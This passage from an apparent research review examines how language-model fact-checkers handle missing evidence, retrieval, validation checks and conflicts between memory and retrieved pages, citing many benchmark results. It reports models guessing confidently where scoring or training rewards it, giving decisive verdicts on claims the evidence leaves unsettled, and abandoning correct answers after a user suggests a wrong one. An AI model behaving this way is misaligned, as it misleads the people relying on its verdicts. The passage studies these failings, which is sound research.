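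A stricter scoring rule would not have exposed the problem. Some fact-checking tests give credit only if the model chooses the right label and cites at least one of the right sentences. Under this rule, fine-tuning raised the model's FEVER score from 76.27% to 93.87%. The model had learned to find and cite the relevant sentence, but its verdict seldom depended on whether that sentence was present.

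Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Immediate Sensitivity on FEVER rose to 99.06% when the training also included claims with their evidence removed. That comparison is the best evidence for the incentive explanation because the model and the claims were the same, but it comes from single training runs with a fixed random seed. FEVER's full training set also has "not enough information" claims, so a system trained on all three labels might keep more of its ability to abstain. However, Deng and colleagues describe training only on claims paired with their evidence as typical of earlier work on fact-checking with language models.

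### Instructions that leave out abstention

A prompt can produce the same tendency without any training. Dharamvaram and Hakak's prompts, for example, rule out abstention at the first step and let a lack of evidence count as refutation at the last. A model that followed these prompts exactly could give a decisive verdict after a search that found nothing, and the fault would then lie with the person who wrote the prompt.

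Other methods have only two labels. FActScore, for example, breaks a text into single claims and marks each one "supported" or "not supported" by Wikipedia. A claim that Wikipedia contradicts gets the same label as one that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) distinguished refuted claims from claims that lacked evidence. They had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, and used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to check claims from the articles against Wikipedia and 133 selected websites. The checker could label a claim "supported", "refuted" or, if the evidence did neither, "insufficient".

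Separating refuted claims from unverifiable ones made a large difference. For articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were unverifiable. With only two labels, nearly 32% would have been "not supported", and a reader who took that to mean "false" would have counted more than twenty times as many errors as the checker found. Some of the unverifiable claims may well be false, but a source that doesn't address them can't show which.

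Saeed and Razniewski generated the articles by following links outwards from one on the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Between the first step and the sixth, the share of unverifiable claims grew from 4% to 43%, while the share of refuted claims stayed below 2%. They attribute the increase to thinner coverage in the sources. If the checker had counted claims it couldn't verify as false, GPT-5-mini would have seemed much less accurate on more obscure subjects.

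Giving a model a separate label for insufficient evidence doesn't guarantee that it will use the label correctly. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 with each label, and counted only 24 claims as refuted and 38 as insufficient. In a smaller sample based on the other websites, the annotator counted seven refuted claims where the checker had counted ten. Both samples are small and only one annotator reviewed them, but they suggest that the checker answered "refuted" too often.

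### How often current models guess

If guessing depends on how developers train their models, it should vary from one developer to another. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a test that measures both what a model knows and whether it recognises the gaps in its knowledge. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, and models must answer without tools.

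The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, got 10 wrong and declined 30, its rate would be 10/40, or 25%, although only 10% of its responses were wrong.

The rate varies widely among leading models. In October 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's newer models had rates of 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) and 55% (GPT-6.2 Sol) (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

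The test also has a net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a refusal, so k is 1. The published results make it possible to work out how some models would do under the other penalties, assuming that they gave the same answers. With no penalty, a model's score is simply its percentage of right answers. (The accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its net score and hallucination rate. All the figures are rounded, so the last column could be off by about three points.)

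| Model | Right answers (score at k = 0) | Wrong answers | Net score (k = 1) | Score at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4% | 54 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks second when wrong answers carry no penalty and falls far behind the others when the penalty is three points. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score of any model on the test, yet it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. It gets enough questions right to make up for the penalty. A model that often guesses can therefore rank first even under a scoring rule that penalizes errors.

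More knowledge doesn't by itself make a model guess less. LFM3-1.7B, a model with fewer than two billion parameters, has a rate of 8%, among the lowest on the test. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at its medium reasoning setting and 11% at its high one. On the earlier version of the test, OpenAI cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this did not reduce accuracy.

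This variation is hard to reconcile with a strong form of Kalai and colleagues' argument, that the popular tests push every developer towards models that guess. Developers evidently have some freedom to choose how cautious their models are. The tests have also begun to change. In its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations into one ranking, Artificial Analysis now gives 5% of the weight to avoiding wrong answers on AA-Omniscience and 10% to accuracy on the same test.

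AA-Omniscience is only indirect evidence about fact-checkers, because it tests recall without search or passages to weigh, and every question has an answer that a model with enough knowledge could give. Its grading also doesn't separate guesses from errors learned as fact. A model that declines a difficult quiz question might still answer "refuted" when a search finds nothing, especially if its prompt defines "refuted" to include that case.

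## The view that poor search and faulty checks cause most errors

A third explanation is that most errors come from the search that precedes the model's verdict and the checks that follow it. If the search misses the decisive page, the model has no sound evidence to judge. If a later check overturns a correct verdict, the final answer is wrong. A developer who accepts this explanation would improve the search and the checks before changing the model.

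### What better evidence adds

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains from better evidence. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already checked. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "true" to "pants on fire" (for false and ridiculous claims), or answer "not enough information".

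DeVerna and colleagues scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six labels, which counts rare labels as much as common ones. A label's F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct, and recall is the share of the claims deserving the label that received it. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o Search almost never used "pants on fire" wrongly (a precision of 1.00) but gave it to only 64% of the claims that deserved it, so its F1 for that label was 0.78. "Not enough information" has no F1 because PolitiFact never uses it. A model that gives this answer therefore lowers its recall for the label PolitiFact chose, but does not lower its precision for any label.

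The table shows macro F1 for some of the models, first without PolitiFact's material and then with six summaries of PolitiFact articles in the input.

| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| o1 (OpenAI's reasoning model) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
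| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Every ordinary model scored between 0.14 and 0.32 from memory alone. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did little better. Web search greatly improved the scores of OpenAI's models but slightly lowered those of Google's, which almost never cited a web page. The summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average, and DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited more by a lack of the right information than by weak reasoning.

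The models' scores from memory are low partly because the rating scale is fine-grained. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy on PolitiFact claims when it only had to choose between true and false. Low starting scores also inflate the percentage gain, which was 21% for GPT-4o Search.

A more serious problem is that the summaries contain PolitiFact's verdicts. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 condense each PolitiFact article into a paragraph and added the verdict in brackets at the end. For 98% of claims, the six summaries included the one for that claim. A model could therefore score well by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict, without weighing any evidence. GPT-4o Search had a similar advantage even without the summaries, since 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim. Repeating the test with the verdicts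 deleted would show how much the evidence contributed.

In the study's appendix, models given an almost perfect search often did not recognise its failures. DeVerna and colleagues prompted them to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, and counted this abstention as correct if the claim's own summary was missing from the input and wrong if it was there. Models typically abstained on fewer than 10% of claims, and often on the wrong ones. The right summary was missing for only about 3% of claims, so a model that abstained on 10% would have been wrong in at least seven abstentions out of ten. Models also often gave a truth label when the right summary was missing, though some of those labels may have been justified, because an article on a similar claim can settle the one in question.

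In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama models on four datasets, including AVeriTeC. They gave the models either passages from a keyword search or the evidence that human annotators had recorded. The annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points.

Usmanova and colleagues repeated the test with a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It labelled 87.3% of them correctly with the annotators' evidence and 38.1% with the search results. They attribute the 49-point difference to retrieval, because the model and the prompt stayed the same. But the model also labelled 81.0% correctly when it saw only the claim. That is 51 claims, four fewer than with the annotators' evidence and 27 more than with the search results.

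If the model had ignored its evidence and answered from memory, its accuracy would have stayed near 81% instead of falling to 38.1%. Irrelevant passages may have misled it, or it may have abstained because the passages didn't settle the claim. Label accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because "not enough evidence" is rarely the correct label in AVeriTeC, so abstaining usually counts as an error.

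### Following the evidence to the verdict

An experimenter can separate search failures from failures at later stages only by recording what the model received. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, recorded this for 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a later set that includes claims written to fool fact-checking systems) and 100 from AVeriTeC. A single model, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, judged every claim from at most eight passages.

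The first half of the experiment made searching easy. The system searched small stores that held only evidence the annotators had recorded: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and the annotators' own questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. A single search retrieved the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The final verdicts were still wrong for 78 of the 293 claims, including 56 for which the model had the complete evidence.

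In one of the errors, the search succeeded and the reasoning was sound, but the final verdict was wrong. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity, and the search returned a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the sentence as refuting evidence, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

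The check that caught this contradiction is one of four validation rules that the program applies after the model answers. If a verdict fails a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information". The table shows how the rules affected the 293 verdicts. The remaining overturned verdicts were wrong both before and after the replacement.

| Rule | Requirement | Verdicts overturned | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected |
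|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | The model must have marked at least one passage, with confidence of 0.6 or more, as agreeing with its verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Attribution review | If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", a second call to the model must confirm who said what, and when | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Conflict declaration | If passages point both ways, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides | 5 | 0 | 3 |
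| Coverage | For "supported", the model must report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attribution review caused most of the loss in accuracy, partly because a list of words triggers it. For example, it examined the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because the program mistook the noun "states" for a reporting verb. On AVeriTeC, the four rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, compared with 66 for a program that always answered "refuted".

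The final label was "not enough information" for 34 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the model had received the complete evidence. The model itself abstained on 15 of them, and the rules overturned its decisive verdicts on the other 18. Without saved copies of the model's replies, all 33 would have looked like unnecessary abstentions by the model.

The rules were only partly to blame for the 18 cases. The model's verdict had been right in ten and wrong in eight. In five of those eight, as in the Labor Day example, the model's reasoning reached the right answer but its verdict contradicted it. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that the program could have recovered the right verdict in all five by following the model's marks on the passages instead of abstaining.

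In the 15 cases where the model itself abstained, it often required a more explicit statement than the annotators did. For example, it did not accept a film's being described as science fiction as proof that it was not horror. It also did not count several AVeriTeC claims as refuted just because they came from satirical or fabricated news sites. Such abstentions aren't clearly faults, since a film can be both science fiction and horror. This account of the abstentions is tentative because Claude proposed the categories and nobody checked them independently.

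Pavlíček and colleagues then gave ten models from eight families the same passages for each claim. Each model abstained on 17 to 82 of the 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The rules produced 85 (18%) of the 476 abstentions, and the models produced the rest. For eight of the ten models, some verdicts contradicted the model's own reading of the passages. This comparison did not use the attribution review, and nobody checked whether its passages contained the complete evidence. But it suggests that faulty checks account for a smaller share of abstentions in most models than in the one used for the main experiment.

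### Searching the full collections

In the second half of the experiment, the same system searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, the archived web pages that come with each claim. Accuracy with a single search fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC.

The search missed more evidence. On the two Wikipedia datasets, the model received all the evidence it needed for 109 claims, down from 127. For 60 of the 99 AVeriTeC claims, the archives lacked at least one page the annotators had cited, and the model received every cited page for only six claims. But the number of correct verdicts shows that missing evidence doesn't explain the fall on the Wikipedia datasets.

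| Claims | Correct with small stores | Correct with full collections |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, not enough information (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information (31) | 25 | 8 |

The system did about as well as before on claims that the evidence could settle. Nearly all the decline came from claims on which it should have abstained. It got 51 of these 65 claims wrong, 48 of them by giving a decisive verdict.

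The small stores contained nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 claims, and the system correctly abstained on 38 of those. For the other 26, the stores contained passages about a related claim, and the system got only 11 right. The model seems able to abstain when the passages are plainly irrelevant, but not when they are on the right subject and leave the claim unsettled. A search of the full Wikipedia nearly always returns something on the subject, which may explain the errors there. However, the two groups of claims may differ in other ways. Some of the 48 decisive verdicts may also have been justified by Wikipedia passages that the annotators missed, which Pavlíček and colleagues did not check.

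An obvious remedy is to let the model search again when it needs more evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on the full collections. In the first, the model judged whether its evidence was sufficient and, if not, wrote a new query. In the second, it planned up to three questions before searching. Neither changed accuracy by more than three points in the main run. The third, an agent that chose its own searches and which pages to read, gained four points on FEVER and six on AVeriTeC but lost five on FEVER 2.0. These differences were all within the margin of error, and the agent made eight to eleven calls to the model per claim instead of about one.

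Repeating the single search with nearly identical inputs changed 32 of the 293 verdicts, so small differences mean little here. In a larger test on 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points below the single search, and the margin of error ruled out a gain of more than about two points. Of the 238 claims that called for abstaining, the agent correctly abstained on 90 and the single search on 67. But the agent also delivered complete evidence for fewer claims and got fewer of the supported and refuted ones right. This model has only nine billion parameters, and a larger one might search more skilfully.

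Usmanova and colleagues found the same limit with Claude Opus 4.8. Allowing a second round of search raised its accuracy on the AVeriTeC sample from 38.1% to 47.6%, still far below the 87.3% it reached with the annotators' evidence. On a sample of climate claims from social media, the second round lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 56.4%. The model triggered a second search on only about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims, so it evidently failed to detect many cases of poor evidence.

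### How memory can steer the search

The search isn't fully independent of the model's memory. SANCTUARY, the system by Dharmavaram and Hakak, and HerO, another system built for AVeriTeC, both use made-up passages generated by the model as search queries. If such a passage supports or refutes the claim, the search may return evidence that does the same. The verdict could then depend entirely on retrieved evidence, even though the model's memory had influenced which evidence was retrieved.

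Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested this by deliberately slanting the queries. They ran a version of HerO based on Llama 3.1 8B on 500 AVeriTeC claims. For each claim, the model wrote supporting, refuting and balanced passages, and the system then searched and reached a verdict separately for each set.

The slant of a search strongly affected which documents it returned. Bakke and Heggelund measured the overlap between two searches by dividing the number of documents that both returned by the number that at least one returned. The overlap was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting searches and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones. So about half of the documents returned by any two searches appeared in only one of them.

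The verdicts changed little. Supporting passages raised the share of "supported" verdicts by four percentage points over the unmodified system and lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts by the same amount. The other slants changed the share of each verdict by less than one point. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the documents may have differed but contained much the same information, or that the final step may have relied on a few key passages that every search found.

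However, totals like these can hide changes that cancel out. For one false claim linking an American politician to hospice fraud, the verdict was "conflicting evidence" with the supporting search, "refuted" with the refuting and balanced searches, and "not enough evidence" with the unmodified system.

The model also refused at least once to write supporting passages for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes Covid-19. In the other conditions, it refused for at most five claims. These refusals could bias a system that relied on such passages, making it search less thoroughly for evidence supporting a controversial claim than for evidence against it.

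The same study gives another reason to doubt that memory alone produces firm verdicts. Without any search, Llama answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of the claims, while the full system, which includes Llama, did so for 2.4%. The two set-ups also differ in their prompts and steps, so the documents may not account for the whole difference.

*Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) examines when passages invented by a language model make useful search queries. On three fact-checking datasets, these passages improved the search and the verdicts, on average, only when the annotators' evidence entailed what the model had written. The model may have been repeating facts from its training text. If so, the technique would help least with obscure or recent claims, which are the ones a fact-checker most needs to search for.

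A wrong guess can distort a search even when it comes from the user. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had ten models search small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so the models could not answer from memory. In some trials, the user named a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the suggestion cut the share of searches that found any evidence for the right answer by 55.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Part of the effect may be mechanical, since a keyword search for the suggested name returns pages that contain it.

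The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5. Z.AI's GLM-5 opened the documents with the right answer as often as before, but its accuracy fell by 21 points. When Xiao and Yu then told the models to look for evidence against their leading answer, MiniMax M2.5 opened such evidence more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. The effects were smaller and less consistent when a model made its own guess before searching, so these results show more clearly how a prior belief can affect a search than how often a model's own memory has that effect.

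### What better search leaves unsettled

Poor search and faulty checks clearly cause many errors, but some of these faults don't cause confident, unsupported verdicts. Validation rules like those of Pavlíček and colleagues are one of several ways to enforce abstention. They can only turn a decisive verdict into an abstention, so they can make a fact-checker too cautious but can't produce an unsupported firm verdict.

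Some of the errors blamed on search are correct responses to bad evidence. *Peerify* (2026) tests whether models can verify claims from peer reviews, and it manually inspected 150 errors. In 83 of them, the model had the right passage but did not label the claim as supported because some fine detail was missing. In another 54, the search had missed the passage, and the model correctly reported that its evidence did not contain the claim. Better search would fix those 54 errors, but none of them was an unsupported verdict. Giving the models the whole paper, which made search unnecessary, did not improve accuracy on harder sets of claims.

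When a poor search leads to a firm verdict, the evidence was inadequate and the model also failed to abstain. Better search provides adequate evidence for claims that someone has documented. It can't do so for the Elderwick fair, whose move nobody wrote about online, or for a Kenyan curfew that left no digital record. It may even make matters worse if it returns more pages that are on the subject but don't settle the claim, as the full Wikipedia did for Pavlíček and colleagues.

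Better search also makes the remaining failures harder to notice. DeVerna and colleagues' system lacked the right summary for about 180 of its 6,137 claims. If a model had invented a verdict for each, its overall accuracy would have fallen by at most three points.

Developers therefore still have to decide what a model should do when the search fails. Abstaining is the cautious choice, but it would have lost Claude Opus 4.8 many correct verdicts, since the model labelled 81% of its AVeriTeC sample correctly without reading any evidence.

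## The view that a fact-checker should use what it remembers

Claude Opus 4.8's 81% suggests that a fact-checker confined to its search results would waste a lot of useful knowledge. Some researchers therefore treat memory as a second source. In their view, a model is at fault only if it remembers wrongly or presents a memory as something it has read.

Retrieved pages can also be mistaken, years out of date, or planted to mislead readers. If a search on the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia returns only a page naming Sydney, the verdict "refuted" is grounded in the evidence but false. A model that can answer correctly from memory shouldn't change its answer because of one bad page, but models often do. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an earlier test in which models gave up a correct answer for incorrect retrieved content in more than 60% of cases, though less often when the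 error was implausible.

Searching also takes time, and it isn't always necessary. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) compare models with people, who rely on memory for common knowledge and search when a claim is specialised. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study in which a search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER's Wikipedia-based claims.

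### How much models can verify from memory

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to label claims as supported or refuted, first from the claim alone and then with the annotators' evidence. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the models.

| Dataset | Claim alone | With the annotators' evidence |
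|---|---|---|
| HOVER (claims that draw on several Wikipedia pages) | 0.53–0.64 | 0.61–0.65 |
| FEVEROUS (other Wikipedia claims) | 0.61–0.64 | 0.76–0.82 |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.72–0.83 | 0.79–0.85 |

The FEVEROUS result is the easiest to interpret because Bernardelle and colleagues sampled equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, so guessing would score 0.5. Models relying on memory scored 11 to 14 points above that, and giving them the evidence added another 14 to 20. The Climate-FEVER scores are less impressive than they look, because the study's other figures imply that about 72% of the Climate-FEVER claims share one label. A program that always gave that label would match the weakest model.

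The same study also supports the argument that search can do harm. Bernardelle and colleagues placed the correct evidence at different points in unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. When the evidence came four-fifths of the way through, Qwen3-8B labelled at most 47% of Climate-FEVER claims correctly, compared with 79% when it saw only the claim. The larger Qwen3-32B was much steadier, and its average accuracy across the datasets stayed above its memory-only score.

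### Checking a claim from the model's internal signals

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, do without search altogether. Their method, INTRA, doesn't ask the model for a verdict. It estimates whether a claim is true from the model's hidden states as it reads the claim:

1. The model processes the claim as if it were its own reply to the request "Generate true statement".
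2. At each of the middle layers (11 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B), INTRA combines the hidden states of all the tokens into a weighted average. Training determines the weights.
3. A simple classifier turns each average into pₗ, the probability that the claim is true, judging from layer l alone.
4. INTRA converts these probabilities to a common scale, q(pₗ), and combines them into a final score, Σ βₗ q(pₗ) + b, where training sets the weights βₗ and the constant b.

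Vazhentsev and colleagues trained INTRA on claims made from PopQA questions and tested it on nine datasets. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen false claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The table compares INTRA running on Llama 3.1 8B with the same Llama model given five search snippets per claim, and with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 answering from memory.

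| Claims | INTRA | Llama with search | GPT-4.1 without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine datasets | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.0 |
| PopQA | 89.3 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| AVeriTeC | 66.7 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| X-Fact (claims in 25 languages) | 57.1 | 73.3 | 62.8 |

INTRA ties with search only when the results include PopQA, the source of INTRA's training data. Without PopQA, search leads 78.3 to 76.2. Search also did better with both of the other models that Vazhentsev and colleagues tried, and it averaged 77.5 across all three models, compared with 73.3 for INTRA. INTRA scored well below its average on AVeriTeC and X-Fact, which contain real claims by people, and did best on simple template sentences about which country a city is in. GPT-4.1's score on AVeriTeC is better evidence for the value of memory, although it comes from a much larger model.

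INTRA takes about 0.06 seconds per claim, compared with 0.95 seconds for the version with search. INTRA outputs only a number, so it can't invent a source, but it also gives readers nothing to check. Vazhentsev and colleagues kept only AVeriTeC's supported and refuted claims, so their results don't show whether INTRA could recognise a claim it should leave undecided.

### Searching only when the model is unsure

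Wang and colleagues propose a compromise: the model answers from memory when its confidence is high and searches otherwise. A model's stated confidence is unreliable, so their method, Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency, measures confidence in two other ways.

The method calculates certainty from the probabilities that the model assigns to the next word when it is about to give a verdict. If the words meaning "true" have a total probability of p_T and those meaning "false" have p_F, certainty is |p_T − p_F|. But if the two most likely words give the same verdict, the method sets certainty to 1, which can exaggerate it. For example, a model that gave "True" 35%, "true" 33% and "False" 32% would count as completely certain.

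To measure consistency, the method has the model write several explanations assuming the claim is true and several assuming it is false. A second program estimates how strongly each pair of explanations contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average estimate. A model that knows Australia's capital is Canberra should still mention Canberra when told to assume the capital is Sydney, so its two sets of explanations will largely agree.

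| | High consistency | Low consistency |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Answer from memory | Search on the points where the explanations conflict |
| Low certainty | Work out what information is missing, then search for it | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence each time |

Combining the two measures gave a better estimate of accuracy than the model's stated confidence did. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on SciFact, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 23.5 percentage points to 12.9. For GPT-4o-mini on HOVER, it fell from 39.4 to 20.8, which is still a large error for a system that uses confidence to decide whether to search.

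The verdicts improved too. Wang and colleagues compared their system with FIRE, which uses the model's stated confidence to decide when to search. With GPT-4o, their system raised the F1 score for false claims from 0.66 to 0.76 on HOVER and from 0.58 to 0.62 on SciFact. Scores also rose in a separate test that kept FIRE's search method and changed only the confidence signal.

Searching for the points in dispute also worked better than a general deep search when the model was certain but inconsistent, scoring 0.66 against 0.58 on SciFact. For claims on which the model was uncertain but consistent, the paper's text contradicts its table about which search did better on two of the three datasets.

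A system like this never searches when the model is certain, consistent and wrong. It therefore works only if confidence separates what the model knows from what it doesn't, and a test on medical exam questions casts doubt on whether it does. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the confidence of Qwen2.5-32B distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The ROC-AUC was 78 on standard licensing questions, where search raised accuracy by only 2.4 points. It was 51, barely better than chance, on specialist questions, where search raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%. Searching every time worked best on the specialist questions.

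She and colleagues found a similar decline when they asked newer models to rate their own confidence. Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 87 on the standard questions to 61 on the specialist ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 54 to 41, meaning it tended to be more confident when wrong. The figures may not carry over to fact-checking, because the questions were multiple-choice and the document store came from the standard exam.

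The time saved may also be small. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) allowed a system an average of half a passage per question. Using confidence to decide which questions got a passage raised accuracy by 0.010 to 0.075 over simpler policies. But the system first had to answer every question from memory, which took nearly as long as answering with one passage. Wang and colleagues' method takes additional time because it involves writing two sets of explanations.

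### When memory and evidence disagree

The case for memory depends on models being able to keep what they know when a page is wrong and still learn from a page that is right. Sun and colleagues tested both abilities with PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), which sorts each model's prior verdicts by confidence and correctness into the four states described earlier. The model then sees evidence against its prior verdict. This evidence is false when the verdict was right and correct when the verdict was wrong.

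The claims came from PolitiFact, the rumour-checking site Snopes and QuanTemp, a collection of numerical claims. GPT-4o made the false evidence, either by replacing names and dates in the real evidence or by writing a new passage that contradicted it. Three scores summarise the results:

- The correction rate is the share of wrong prior verdicts that the model puts right after reading correct evidence.
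- The persistence rate is the share of right prior verdicts that it keeps after reading false evidence.
- The margin is the correction rate plus the persistence rate, minus 1.

A positive margin means that correct evidence changes wrong verdicts at a higher rate than false evidence changes right ones. A model that always followed the evidence would have a correction rate of 1 and a persistence rate of 0, giving a margin of 0. A model that always ignored the evidence would also have a margin of 0, so only a model that can distinguish good evidence from bad scores well.

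Sun and colleagues calculate their overall margin by adding the margin for confident verdicts to the margin for uncertain ones, so it can range from −2 to 2. The table shows the two parts separately, and both can be calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Persistence when confidently right | Correction when confidently wrong | Margin when confident | Margin when uncertain | Overall margin |
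|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.70% | 40.75% | +0.125 | +0.110 | +0.235 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.33% | 43.65% | 0.000 | +0.085 | +0.085 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 49.43% | 42.76% | −0.078 | +0.074 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.59% | 29.75% | −0.197 | +0.082 | −0.115 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.59% | 26.36% | −0.020 | −0.170 | −0.190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.23% | 24.73% | −0.350 | −0.171 | −0.521 |
| Llama3-8B | 29.95% | 30.80% | −0.393 | −0.268 | −0.661 |

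Only DeepSeek-V3 had a positive margin when it was confident. False evidence overturned 70% of Llama3-8B's confident, correct verdicts, while correct evidence changed only 31% of its confident, wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini accepted correct evidence on fewer than a quarter of the claims it was confidently wrong about.

Greater accuracy from memory did not make a model better at resisting false evidence. Qwen3-32B gave the right verdict from memory on 88% of claims and DeepSeek-V3 on 64%, but false evidence reduced the accuracy of both to about 45%. Size seemed to help within the Llama 3 family, since the 70-billion-parameter version had a margin of +0.50.

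Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When DeepSeek-V3 gave the same prior verdict on a claim every time, that verdict was wrong about 35% of the time, and the figure for GPT-4o-mini was similar. A fact-checker that skipped the search for those claims would have kept the errors. Wang and colleagues' two measures are stricter than repeated agreement, but they would also miss a false verdict that the model gave confidently and explained consistently.

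Negative margins are puzzling, because a model could do better by always trusting the evidence or by always ignoring it. The quality of the evidence may partly explain them. Sun and colleagues told GPT-4o to make its false passages convincing, whereas some of the real evidence hardly bears on the claim. For example, one claim, labelled false, is that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts. The evidence printed for it describes the law as a blueprint for federal legislation but doesn't mention the state's finances, so a model that kept a wrong verdict after reading it wasn't ignoring a refutation.

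A smaller test on health claims, which had more than two labels, also suggests that the results depend on the material. Llama3-8B accepted correct evidence on 73.59% of the claims it was confidently wrong about, more than twice its rate in the main test, and its margin was close to zero.

The right response to the Romney passage is to abstain, but PAVE's main test doesn't allow it. Under the test's prompt, the model must use both the information provided and its internal knowledge, and answer only "support" or "refute". Sun and colleagues also removed claims on which a model declined to answer, and they left out cases where the retrieved passages contradict one another. PAVE therefore measures whether a model follows its memory or the evidence when it must choose a verdict, but not whether it would abstain if it could.

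### Events after the end of training

Sun and colleagues also tested the models on 3,995 news events from 2024 and 2025, after the models' training data ended. They used only true claims that the models had first labelled "refute", and then gave the models correct evidence.

Some models accepted evidence about recent events much more readily than evidence about older claims. Llama3-8B corrected 94.81% of its confident errors about recent events, up from 30.80% in the main test, and GPT-4o-mini corrected 54.00%, up from 24.73%. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose only slightly, from 40.75% to 46.58%. The rate fell for Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 43.65% to 28.65%, and for Phi-4, from 42.76% to 24.39%. Sun and colleagues conclude that models generally acquire new knowledge more readily than they revise a confident error.

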